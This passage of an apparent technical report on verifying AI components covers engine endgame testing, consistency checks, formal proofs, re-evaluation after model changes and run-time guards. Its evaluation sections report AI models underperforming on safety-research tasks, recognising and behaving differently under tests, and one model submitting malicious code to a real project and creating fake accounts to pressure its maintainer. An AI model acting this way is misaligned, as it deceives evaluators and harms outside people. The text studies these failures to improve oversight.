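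Expert reference works have the same weakness. In *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran an exact solver on problems from a well-known book by the Go grandmaster Cho Chikun, in which a player has to save a group of stones from capture. For one problem, Cho gives a single correct first move, but the solver proved that another also works. A tester who used the book as the oracle would have marked that move wrong. In another problem, the solver chose a move that the book treats as a failure because it saves the group but secures less territory. Neither was wrong in this case, because the book and the solver used different criteria for success.

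### Chess endgames

Evaluators can check answers they cannot judge themselves if a computer has already worked out the correct ones. Endgame tablebases give the result of perfect play for every chess position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, 2021) used them to check Leela Chess Zero in a selection of endgames with three, four and five pieces. The five-piece test used a 1% sample of one difficult endgame, king, queen and rook against king and queen. Haque kept only positions in which the choice of move affects the result, and counted a mistake when Leela turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

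| Visits per move | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.0092% | 0.2306% | 1.8573% |
| 400 | 0% | 0.0034% | 0.0857% |
| 800 | 0% | 0.0012% | 0.0516% |
| 1,600 | 0% | 0.0004% | 0.0278% |

With 1,600 visits, Leela made 89 mistakes in about 20.6 million four-piece positions and about 230 in the 830,716 five-piece positions.

The networks made some of their mistakes in positions that people find easy. Haque grouped positions by their distance from checkmate and found that Leela's network failed more often at distances with few positions, even when checkmate was close. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) tested Stockfish's network without search on wins with a queen and rook against a single pawn. In 87% of the 2,388 positions it got wrong, the pawn was under attack. Human players usually take such a pawn, which leaves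 the opponent with only a king.

Search corrected most of these mistakes, but it sometimes replaced a correct move with a wrong one. In one of Haque's positions, where each side has a king and a pawn, Leela's network gives the winning pawn move a slightly higher prior than a king move that only draws (35.6% against 34.8%). But it gives the position after the king move a higher value (0.146 against 0.105), and values count for more than priors as visits accumulate. Leela therefore chose the king move at 400, 800 and 1,600 visits. At about 2,200 visits, the search reached positions where both pawns had become queens, which the network evaluated as won. Leela chose the winning move from about 2,700 visits. In a five-piece position, it chose correctly with up to 36 visits and wrongly from 37 to 80,187. A tester who has checked a position at one search budget therefore cannot assume that the move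 will still be correct at a larger one.

### Go endgames

A Go board fills up during play, so nobody can build tables of positions with only a few stones left. Exact solvers work only on small boards or in endgames with a special structure. Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe published 22 endgame problems in which the remaining play consists of separate local fights. A solver can analyse each fight on its own and combine the results, which is far quicker than searching the whole board.

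*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compares KataGo with such a solver. In each of 22 problems, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. KataGo's strong network chose a correct move in 58.2% of these problems without search and in 73.6% with 100 visits, averaged over five runs. On 126 positions from games of perfect play, the figures were 94.3% and 98.3%. Many of those positions have 4 to 10 winning moves, whereas the 22 problems usually have one or two. The success rate depends heavily on which endgames the testers choose.

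Husna and Müller then doubled the search budget ten times, to 102,400 visits. The strong network's success rate first rose and then began to fall. In one problem, KataGo never found the only winning move, even with more than 200,000 visits. It estimated White's chance of winning at below 40%, when the true figure was 100%. In another, it chose a winning move after 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one when it searched further.

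KataGo also played against the solver from theoretically won positions, and kept the win in 90.8% of them. Husna and Müller give the search budget as 500 visits per move. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, a set of slides by Haque, Husna and colleagues, reports 109 wins and 11 losses at 100 visits. Since 109 out of 120 is 90.8%, both accounts probably describe the same games, and one of the budgets is a mistake. The difference matters because KataGo is superhuman at 500 visits by both of the estimates given earlier, but by only one at 100 visits.

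### From endgames to whole games

These results prove that strong programs are imperfect, but they do not give an error rate for the rest of the game. Leela's error rate rose with each extra piece, which might suggest a much higher rate with 32 pieces on the board. But a typical middlegame position may have many moves that preserve the result, while Haque left out endgame positions in which every move led to the same result. The Go problems also leave unusually little room for error, because half a point decides each one and human experts composed them to be hard.

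Some games are small enough to solve completely. Husna and Müller cite a study of awari, a traditional African board game, in which two top programs that people had thought almost perfect chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-type programs on Chomp, a game in which two players take turns removing squares from a grid and whoever takes the last, "poisoned" square loses. On a 10-by-11 board, the standard program got the first move wrong in all 60 test games.

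The team then added the solver's answers to the training, and the new program played 60 games without a mistake. But from random starting positions, it chose a correct move in only 29 of 35 cases. A program can play whole games perfectly and still make errors in positions that its own play avoids. Similarly, a component that scores perfectly on the few questions with known answers may still get others wrong.

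Evaluators can also use known answers to test the warning signs they plan to rely on. For example, they can first check how often a program's low confidence accompanies its mistakes on tablebase positions.

### Consistency checks

Evaluators can sometimes detect an error without knowing any right answer. Haque and colleagues point out that Go programs playing against themselves win some games as Black and some as White. Perfect play from the same starting position would always give the same result, so the program must have made a mistake in at least one of those games, though nobody can say which move it was.

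*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this idea into a general method, a form of metamorphic testing. If a model's answers to related questions conflict, at least one of them is wrong, and the size of the conflict gives a minimum error. For example, if two evaluations should be equal but differ by d, at least one is wrong by d/2 or more.

For chess, they compared Leela's evaluations of positions that must have the same value, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The evaluation should not change when a player makes the only legal move or the move Leela recommends. It also should not change when the board is rotated or reflected, provided there are no pawns and neither side can castle. With 400 visits, a rotation or reflection changed the evaluation by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of 200,000 positions, and playing the recommended move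 did so in 0.03% of 400,000 positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, then put the chance at 0% once Black had played it.

Increasing search eightfold reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program that looked for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many of the larger failures as random sampling.

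Fluri and colleagues also tested language models on forecasts, whose correct answers are not yet known. They counted an inconsistency as a strong violation if it scored above 0.2 on their scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
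| Forecasts of a sports record never get worse over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The models' random variation explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test.

For legal judgments, the team asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then changed the suspects' criminal records and asked again. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. A separate model judged whether a case involved a human rights violation. Half of its "no violation" verdicts changed when the team reworded the fact it weighted most heavily, but few changed when they reworded a random fact.

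### Why consistent answers can be wrong

Consistency checks can show the minimum number of errors. If 10% of separate pairs of answers conflict, at least 5% of the answers are wrong. The checks can't show the maximum, because both answers in a consistent pair can be wrong. A chess program that rated every position a draw would pass all the chess checks. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) notes that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question would pass three of its ten checks.

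Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the profit a bettor could make from it. Suppose a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election. A bettor could bet against both parties, paying 40 cents for each bet and receiving a dollar for each party that loses. At least one party must lose, so the bettor pays 80 cents in total and gets back at least a dollar.

Across a range of models, this measure correlated with accuracy. For one check on conditional probabilities, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites. Other checks were much less informative. On questions made from news articles, models that gave less consistent probabilities for an event and its opposite were, if anything, slightly better forecasters. Some of the correlation arises because stronger models are better at both staying consistent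 and forecasting.

The correlation becomes less useful once developers aim for consistency directly. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove conflicts, which made it more consistent on the checks they used but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its results on other checks. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the check that compares opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations of the rewording check rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

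Evidence about newer models is mixed. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most language models did very well on two simple checks, one of which was whether they gave a bitcoin price above $220,000 no higher a probability than a price above $200,000. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a small model to forecast better reduced its inconsistency on the betting measure by 15%, but the model became less consistent about events and their opposites.

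Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* that a forecasting system based on GPT-5.1 still contradicted itself. They compared several ways of correcting it, measuring accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. A language model without special training, asked to reconcile the forecasts, removed every measured conflict but made the forecasts less accurate, worsening the Brier score by 4%. A model trained to reconcile them by reading the reasoning behind each one removed 82–90% of the inconsistency and improved the score by 9.3%. Without that reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%.

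### Machine-checked proofs

A consistency check that followed a chess program's recommended moves to checkmate would show only that one series of replies loses, while a proof must cover every reply. The Go solver that Shih and colleagues used does this by building a tree with an answer to each move the opponent could make, leaving out only moves that provably make no difference. In the problem where it found an answer missing from Cho's book, its network's evaluations of the positions after the first two moves were wrong. The proof is still valid because the network only guides the search.

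Proof checkers such as Lean apply the same principle to mathematics. A proof's author writes each step in a formal language, and the checker accepts it only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. If AI agents write the proof, nobody has to know how often they make mistakes, because an unreliable agent only takes longer to produce a proof that passes.

A reader still has to trust the formal statement. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is short: if n is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. A reader can check that the formal version matches this without following the proof. If the formal version left out "positive", it would be false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and a sound checker would never accept a proof of it.

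A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because the proof succeeds. In Lean, natural numbers cannot be negative, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose a bank wants proof that no withdrawal can make an account's balance negative. If the author represents the balance as a natural number, the claim is automatically true. A correct proof of it would be useless to the bank, because the claim holds even for a program that lets customers withdraw more than they have.

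The checker can also have bugs. The part of Lean that checks proofs is small, and people have written independent checkers that can repeat its checks. Lean can also list the axioms that a proof uses, which exposes any step the author assumed without proving. These precautions matter more when the author is an AI system trained to get proofs accepted, because such training would also reward exploiting a bug.

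A proof about a program's source code applies to the running system only if the compiler and the hardware preserve the program's meaning. The classifiers that failed when they ran at a different numerical precision show how a correct proof can describe something other than the system in use.

Within these limits, machine-checked proof is the strongest remedy for the missing oracle, because it works no matter how much more capable the proof's author is than its reader. But the claim to be proved must be stated formally, and no one has a formula for a fair bail decision. Nor can any proof available today settle who will win an election in 2028.

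### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed extending this approach from theorems to actions. Their design has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, in a form that others can check

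The proof may establish a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

For example, suppose an AI system controls the outflow from a reservoir that can hold 100 units of water and now holds 50. In the world model, between 2 and 4 units flow in every hour. The specification requires that the reservoir never run dry or overflow. The AI system proposes releasing 3 units an hour for 20 hours. The level can then rise or fall by at most 1 unit an hour, so it stays between 30 and 70, and the plan meets the specification. Nobody needs to know how the system chose the plan to check it this way.

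If a storm brings in 6 units an hour, however, the reservoir overflows within 17 hours and the proof does not apply. Critics of the proposal object that this problem is unavoidable, because nobody can model the physical world well enough. Engineers can measure the flow into a reservoir, but they have no comparable equations for how a new drug affects every patient, or how a million people will respond to what a chatbot tells them. Even the two-aircraft proofs for ACAS Xu assumed perfect sensors and instant compliance with every advisory. If an AI system has to write the world model because the subject is too complex for people, they may be unable to judge whether the model is correct, and would again lack an oracle.

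Defenders reply that a world model can be incomplete and still be useful, as long as it allows for enough uncertainty. An engineer could assume an inflow from 0 to 10 units an hour and accept only plans that are safe throughout that range. Builders of bridges and aircraft already depend on approximate models with safety margins. People can also test a written model against measurements, which is hard to do with assumptions hidden in a network's weights.

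This reply is convincing for a reservoir, where a few measurable quantities determine the harm, but much weaker for a general assistant. A model loose enough to cover everything people might do with the assistant's answers would probably rule out every useful answer, and a tighter model would leave out some of the ways those answers could cause harm.

The main attempt to put the proposal into practice has since changed direction. Dalrymple launched the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), initially focusing on software that controls physical systems. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) described its decision to stop selecting a team for the programme's machine-learning part and to broaden its work on tools to areas such as software and hardware verification. The revised plan in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* is to build an open-source toolkit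 that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce formally verified work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to rapid progress in frontier AI and says the agency will apply the tools to cybersecurity. Dalrymple has become a technical adviser.

ARIA does not give the modelling objection as its reason, but the objection is weaker in the new area. A program's source code is an exact description of what the program should do, so engineers have to model much less of the world. They would still have to model the hardware and the attackers, and a proof about the code would not stop an employee from giving away a password.

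## Keeping evidence valid when a model changes

A test result or a proof applies to one version of a component, set up in one way and used for one purpose. If Collins retrained its cruise-level network on newer flights, the old results would apply only to the previous version. Evidence can also stop applying even when the weights stay the same, for example if an airline installs the network in a different type of aircraft.

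| Change | What engineers must redo | What they can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or fine-tuning | Proofs, failure-rate estimates, searches for worst cases | The specification, the test inputs, known counterexamples |
| New tools, such as web access | The hazard analysis, and tests of everything the tools make possible | Results for uses where the tools stay off |
| More computation at run time | Tests of the whole system at the new budget | Proofs about the network alone |
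| New users | The overall failure rate | Failure rates for each kind of input, weighted for the new mix |
| A changed environment | Proofs about control loops, and the check that real inputs stay inside the operational domain | Proofs about the network's outputs for inputs still in the stated set |

When the users change, engineers can often update the operational profile and recalculate the failure rate without running new tests. The calculation fails if the new users ask a kind of question that the old users never asked.

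Retraining invalidates the most evidence because it can change every weight. Even an improvement can cause new failures, as Sandmann and colleagues found when they adjusted Leela's chess network. Old counterexamples are still worth running, since a new version that fails them has not been fixed, but passing them shows little about other inputs. If a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can retrain it too. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that removing dangerous material from biological models' training data was an effective safeguard but might not survive fine-tuning.

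### Comparing the new version with the old

For small changes, engineers can carry over part of a failure-rate estimate. The new version can fail on an input only if the old version also fails there or the two give different outputs, so:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of inputs on which the versions differ

Engineers can measure the share of inputs on which two versions differ without knowing the right answers. If the versions agree on all of 30,000 independent inputs from real use, engineers can be 95% confident that they differ on fewer than 1 in 10,000. Adding this to the old version's error limit of 3 in 10,000 gives a limit of 4 in 10,000 for the new version, with at least 90% confidence because either limit could be wrong. This method works well when engineers round the weights to fit a cheaper chip, but it is little use for two versions of a language model, which rarely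 give identical answers.

### Re-verifying a slightly changed network

A proof about the old network does not prove anything about the new one, but a verifier can use it to decide where to split the problem. The small network in the section on proofs has the output y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the requirement is y ≤ 2.5. The proof took five bound calculations, but only three of them, one for each final part, gave an upper bound of 2.5 or less.

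Suppose retraining changes the first sum to 1.1x₁ + x₂. A verifier that starts again would need the same five calculations. One that starts from the old parts needs only three:

- If the first ReLU is off, y ≤ 2.
- If both are on, y = 2.1x₁ ≤ 2.1.
- If only the first is on, y = 1.1x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.1.

The requirement still holds. If the weight had changed to 1.6 instead, the second part would give y = 2.6x₁, and the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 would be a counterexample. Reusing the splits is safe because the verifier recalculates every bound with the new weights.

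In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) built this idea into a tool called IVAN. IVAN also removes splits that helped little in the old proof and tries the most useful ones first. In their worked example, a fresh proof takes nine bound calculations, reusing the old parts takes five, and the full method takes three. On average, IVAN was 3.8 times as fast as a fresh proof on the ACAS Xu networks and 2.4 times as fast on image classifiers. Ugare and colleagues also proved that if the weights change by less than a certain amount, the new proof needs exactly the same splits as the old one.

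*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) applies the idea to solvers like Reluplex. If the old network had a counterexample, the solver first looks for a new one that activates the same ReLUs. The time saved depends on how much the network has changed. IVAN requires the new network to have the same architecture as the old one. Neither method makes it possible to verify a network that was already too large to verify.

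### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application before a manufacturer changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. For a component that improves with new data, this could mean an application for every update. Since Congress changed the law in 2022, a manufacturer can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

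In its final guidance on AI-enabled devices, issued in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers for a description of each planned change, a protocol for making and testing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. The protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the component, judge the result and release the update. A plan for a scan classifier might allow retraining on images from a new make of scanner, provided that the new version finds at least 95% of tumours in a reserved set of scans and does no worse than the old version for any age group. The manufacturer would not release a version that failed either condition. The plan would not cover using the classifier to detect a different disease.

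The reserved scans lose value if the manufacturer uses them too often. Suppose an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer tests 20 such versions and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. A good protocol therefore limits the number of attempts or requires new scans.

Change plans suit components whose changes people can list and whose answers they can check. A new version of a general-purpose model may improve at thousands of tasks, including some its developer never considered.

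### Why a failed task is weak evidence

Developers of general models use capability evaluations to find out whether a new version can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. A single success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure doesn't prove that it lacks the ability, because it may have been missing a tool, run out of tokens, refused the task or done less than it could.

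Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes an OpenAI experiment that measured the last of these. Researchers gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the tasks were described as safety research, and about 16% when they were described as capabilities work. Marcus Williams of OpenAI says the team has no evidence of a deliberate strategy, and that the model may simply regard the tasks as dubious without refusing them. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who saw only the 10% result would have underestimated the model's ability.

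Elicitation is evaluators' effort to bring out the most a model can do. They can improve the prompt, supply tools, allow more tokens and attempts, train the model further on similar tasks, or switch off safeguards that would block it. They can also improve the scaffold, the software that runs the model's commands and returns the results.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much some of these steps matter. They gave six models far larger token budgets than evaluators usually allow, summarised the models' earlier work when it grew too long, and let them submit more than one answer.

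| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

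The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points without it. Evaluators need to decide which condition matches the danger they are studying, because an intruder can see whether a break-in worked, but someone asking an expert question usually can't tell whether the answer is correct.

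Even with the larger budgets, the models did not always reach their limits. On a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that the cap on computation affects how fast AI appears to be progressing.

### Thresholds and safety margins

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer has committed to stronger safeguards. Evaluators set a warning score below the threshold to allow for abilities they failed to elicit and for progress before the next test. Suppose a score of 60% would indicate a dangerous level of skill. If better elicitation might add 12 points and new tools might add another 8 before the next test, the warning score should be 40%.

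An average gain is a poor basis for the margin because the gains McFadyen and colleagues measured varied widely between models. Newer models also usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a margin based on last year's models may be too small for this year's.

Developers can also express the margin in computation. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computation. It aimed for a sixfold margin so that a model could not cross a threshold between two tests. This approach works if a model's abilities rise fairly smoothly with effective compute.

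In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, which concerns weapons that are not novel. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

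The case for threshold tests is that they commit a developer to act on a stated result and give outsiders something definite to dispute. If ability grows gradually, the margin also gives the developer time to prepare. Mowshowitz worries that a new version could improve by more than the margin. AISI's findings on hacking tasks make that worry reasonable. The length of task that models could complete alone was doubling every few months, the doubling sped up, and recent models exceeded the earlier trend.

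Testing the new version before its public release could still reveal the jump, if the elicitation is good. But the developer's own staff may already be using the model by then, and safeguards that take months to build would be late. The judgement on Mythos 5.2 is therefore weaker evidence about its successor, and it can support a safety case built on inability only for the version that Anthropic tested.

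### How tests wear out

A test can lose its value even when the model and its use stay the same. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real faults in open-source software. A model receives the code and a description of the fault, and automated tests check whether its repair works. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

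OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests checked for details that the problem description never mentioned. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another, the description covered only one of the three faults that the original programmer had fixed, but the tests checked all three.

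These flaws matter more as models improve, because the faulty problems make up a growing share of those left unsolved. At a score of 50%, the 82 problems could account for at most a third of a model's failures. At 80.9%, the best score when OpenAI wrote, they could account for more than four-fifths.

The second problem was contamination, meaning that the models had been trained on the tasks or their solutions. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or the exact wording of some descriptions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of its score, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months.

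Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but the errors don't cancel out, because contamination differs from model to model. The evaluation group METR (2026) also found a gap between the test and real work. Four maintainers of three of the software projects reviewed repairs that had passed the automated tests and would have rejected many of them.

The research group Epoch AI now labels the SWE-bench Verified benchmark "flawed". Its *SWE-bench Verified* page also shows how a change in the test can look like a change in the model. In February 2026, the group upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits, and scores rose significantly. It re-ran key models and removed the older results from its default graph.

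OpenAI switched to SWE-Bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and recommends tasks that experts write privately. For a safety decision, evaluators can also hold back some problems until the final test. Running the old model on the new problems then shows whether a change in score comes from the model or from the test.

### When a model recognises a test

New test problems do not help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and otherwise misbehaves in 10% of cases. If it recognises 2% of tests, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 9.8%. If a later version recognises 90% of tests, they will measure 1%. The later version looks almost ten times as safe, although its behaviour in use is the same.

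In November 2025, UK AISI reported no sabotage of research by three Anthropic models, but listed models recognising tests among the problems it still had to work on. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes test runs realistic enough that the models could not reliably tell them from real use. In later UK AISI tests that began with sabotage already under way, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. UK AISI advised caution about these results, partly because models were getting better at recognising tests.

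An incident in July 2026 made the problem more pressing. During a UK AISI hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that no harm resulted. To see how common such behaviour was, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated exercises with a permitted target (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and examined the models' written reasoning in the exercises where they did not try.

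| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not permitted |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

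Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they much more often raised the possibility that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better training. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it in their written reasoning, since Mythos 5 identified the test's purpose in 45% of cases when the researchers asked afterwards.

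The two zeros in the table are not equally trustworthy. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, so it might attack where an attack is easier. Results from an older model also cannot replace results from a newer one, since the rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

Recognition can also make a test overstate the danger, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may do things it would avoid in real use. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret. But models can also mistake real surroundings for simulated ones, as Mythos 5 did when it described the real maintainer as simulated. In separate incidents that Anthropic investigated, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration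 mistake had connected it to the real internet. In 0.76% of its own internal use, OpenAI found signs that its models thought they were in a simulation.

Asking a model what it would do does not solve the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The more of this information Mythos 5 had, the more often it said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in every run that included all 16 pieces.

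Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work, as OpenAI does when it replays recent conversations using a new model. They can also report both how often a model suspected it was being tested and how often it misbehaved. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful actions as important evidence even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is much weaker evidence, because the suspicion may be why it behaved well.

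## Guarding a component while it runs

Engineers gather most of their evidence about a learned component before it enters service, but they can also limit the harm it does while running by adding a guard, a simpler part that watches the component and takes over when necessary. This is called run-time assurance. Its main advantage is that the safety proof covers the guard rather than the component. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the proof therefore gets no harder as the component becomes more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when the component changes. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the component itself.

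### The Simplex design

The best-known form of run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while a system was running. It has three parts:

- a high-performance controller, here the learned component, which comes with no guarantee of safety
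- a backup controller, which may perform worse but is simple enough to verify
- a monitor, which decides which of the two is in control

The monitor has to switch to the backup early enough for it to succeed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one way to decide when the backup should take over. At regular intervals, the monitor calculates whether the system would stay safe if the learned controller ran for one more interval and the backup then took over. If so, the learned controller continues. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately. It can still keep the system safe because the previous check established that it could take over at this point.

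### Stopping a vehicle

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The backup controller brakes at 5 m/s². The monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, and in that time the learned controller may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². In the worst case:

- During the interval, the vehicle travels 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² ≈ 2.0 m and reaches 20.2 m/s.
- Braking from that speed takes 20.2² / (2 × 5) ≈ 40.8 m.

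The total is 42.8 m, so the monitor lets the learned controller continue only if the obstacle is at least 43 m away. The calculation does not depend on how the controller works or how large its network is. A slower monitor would require a longer distance, about 69 m if it ran only once a second.

It also depends on the brakes. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. If the monitor starts braking at 43 m, the vehicle will hit the obstacle at about 7.5 m/s, even though the monitor and the backup both worked as designed.

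The designers could assume braking of only 3 m/s², which covers worse roads but raises the switching distance to 70 m. On a dry road, the vehicle would stop about 30 m short of the obstacle. The larger margin would often make the guard intervene needlessly, when the learned controller was about to brake anyway.

The monitor and backup must also run in every cycle, because an operating system fault that crashes either one removes the protection, however good the proof is.

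### Simulating the backup

A short formula is enough to calculate the safe states for a car braking in a straight line. For an aircraft, engineers may not be able to calculate all the safe states in advance, so the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre during the flight. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does this on F-16 fighters. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, and compares that path with a terrain map. If the path would come within a buffer distance of the ground, the system carries out the manoeuvre.

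Simulation also lets a system use a backup that nobody has verified. The monitor accepts a new backup plan only if a simulation shows that it is safe. If the backup fails to produce a safe plan, the system follows the last plan that passed. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that this method prevents collisions within groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks, even though the networks occasionally produce unsafe commands. The proof still relies on the model used in the simulation.

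### Shields and barrier functions

Simplex replaces the learned controller's command, which can be abrupt. A shield removes only the unsafe options and lets the learned controller choose among the rest. Suppose the vehicle in the example can accelerate, hold its speed or brake, and the obstacle is 42.5 m away. Accelerating for another interval would require 42.8 m, while holding its speed would require 42.0 m. The shield rules out accelerating and leaves the other two options.

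Shields are also useful during reinforcement learning, when a controller may try dangerous actions as it learns. Developers can instead reduce the reward for dangerous actions, but the right penalty is hard to set and doesn't guarantee that the controller will be safe in operation.

A control barrier function adjusts the command gradually. It is a function h of the system's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe. For the vehicle, h can be the distance that would be left over after full braking, where d is the distance to the obstacle and v is the speed:

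h = d − v²/10

The guard limits how fast h may fall. One possible rule is that h may fall by at most h metres per second, so the limit tightens as the spare distance shrinks. If a is the acceleration, h falls at v + va/5 metres per second, and the rule becomes:

a ≤ 5(h/v − 1)

At 20 m/s, ignoring the delay between checks, this gives:

| Distance to obstacle | Spare distance, h | Highest acceleration allowed |
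|---|---|---|
| 68 m | 28 m | 2 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² |

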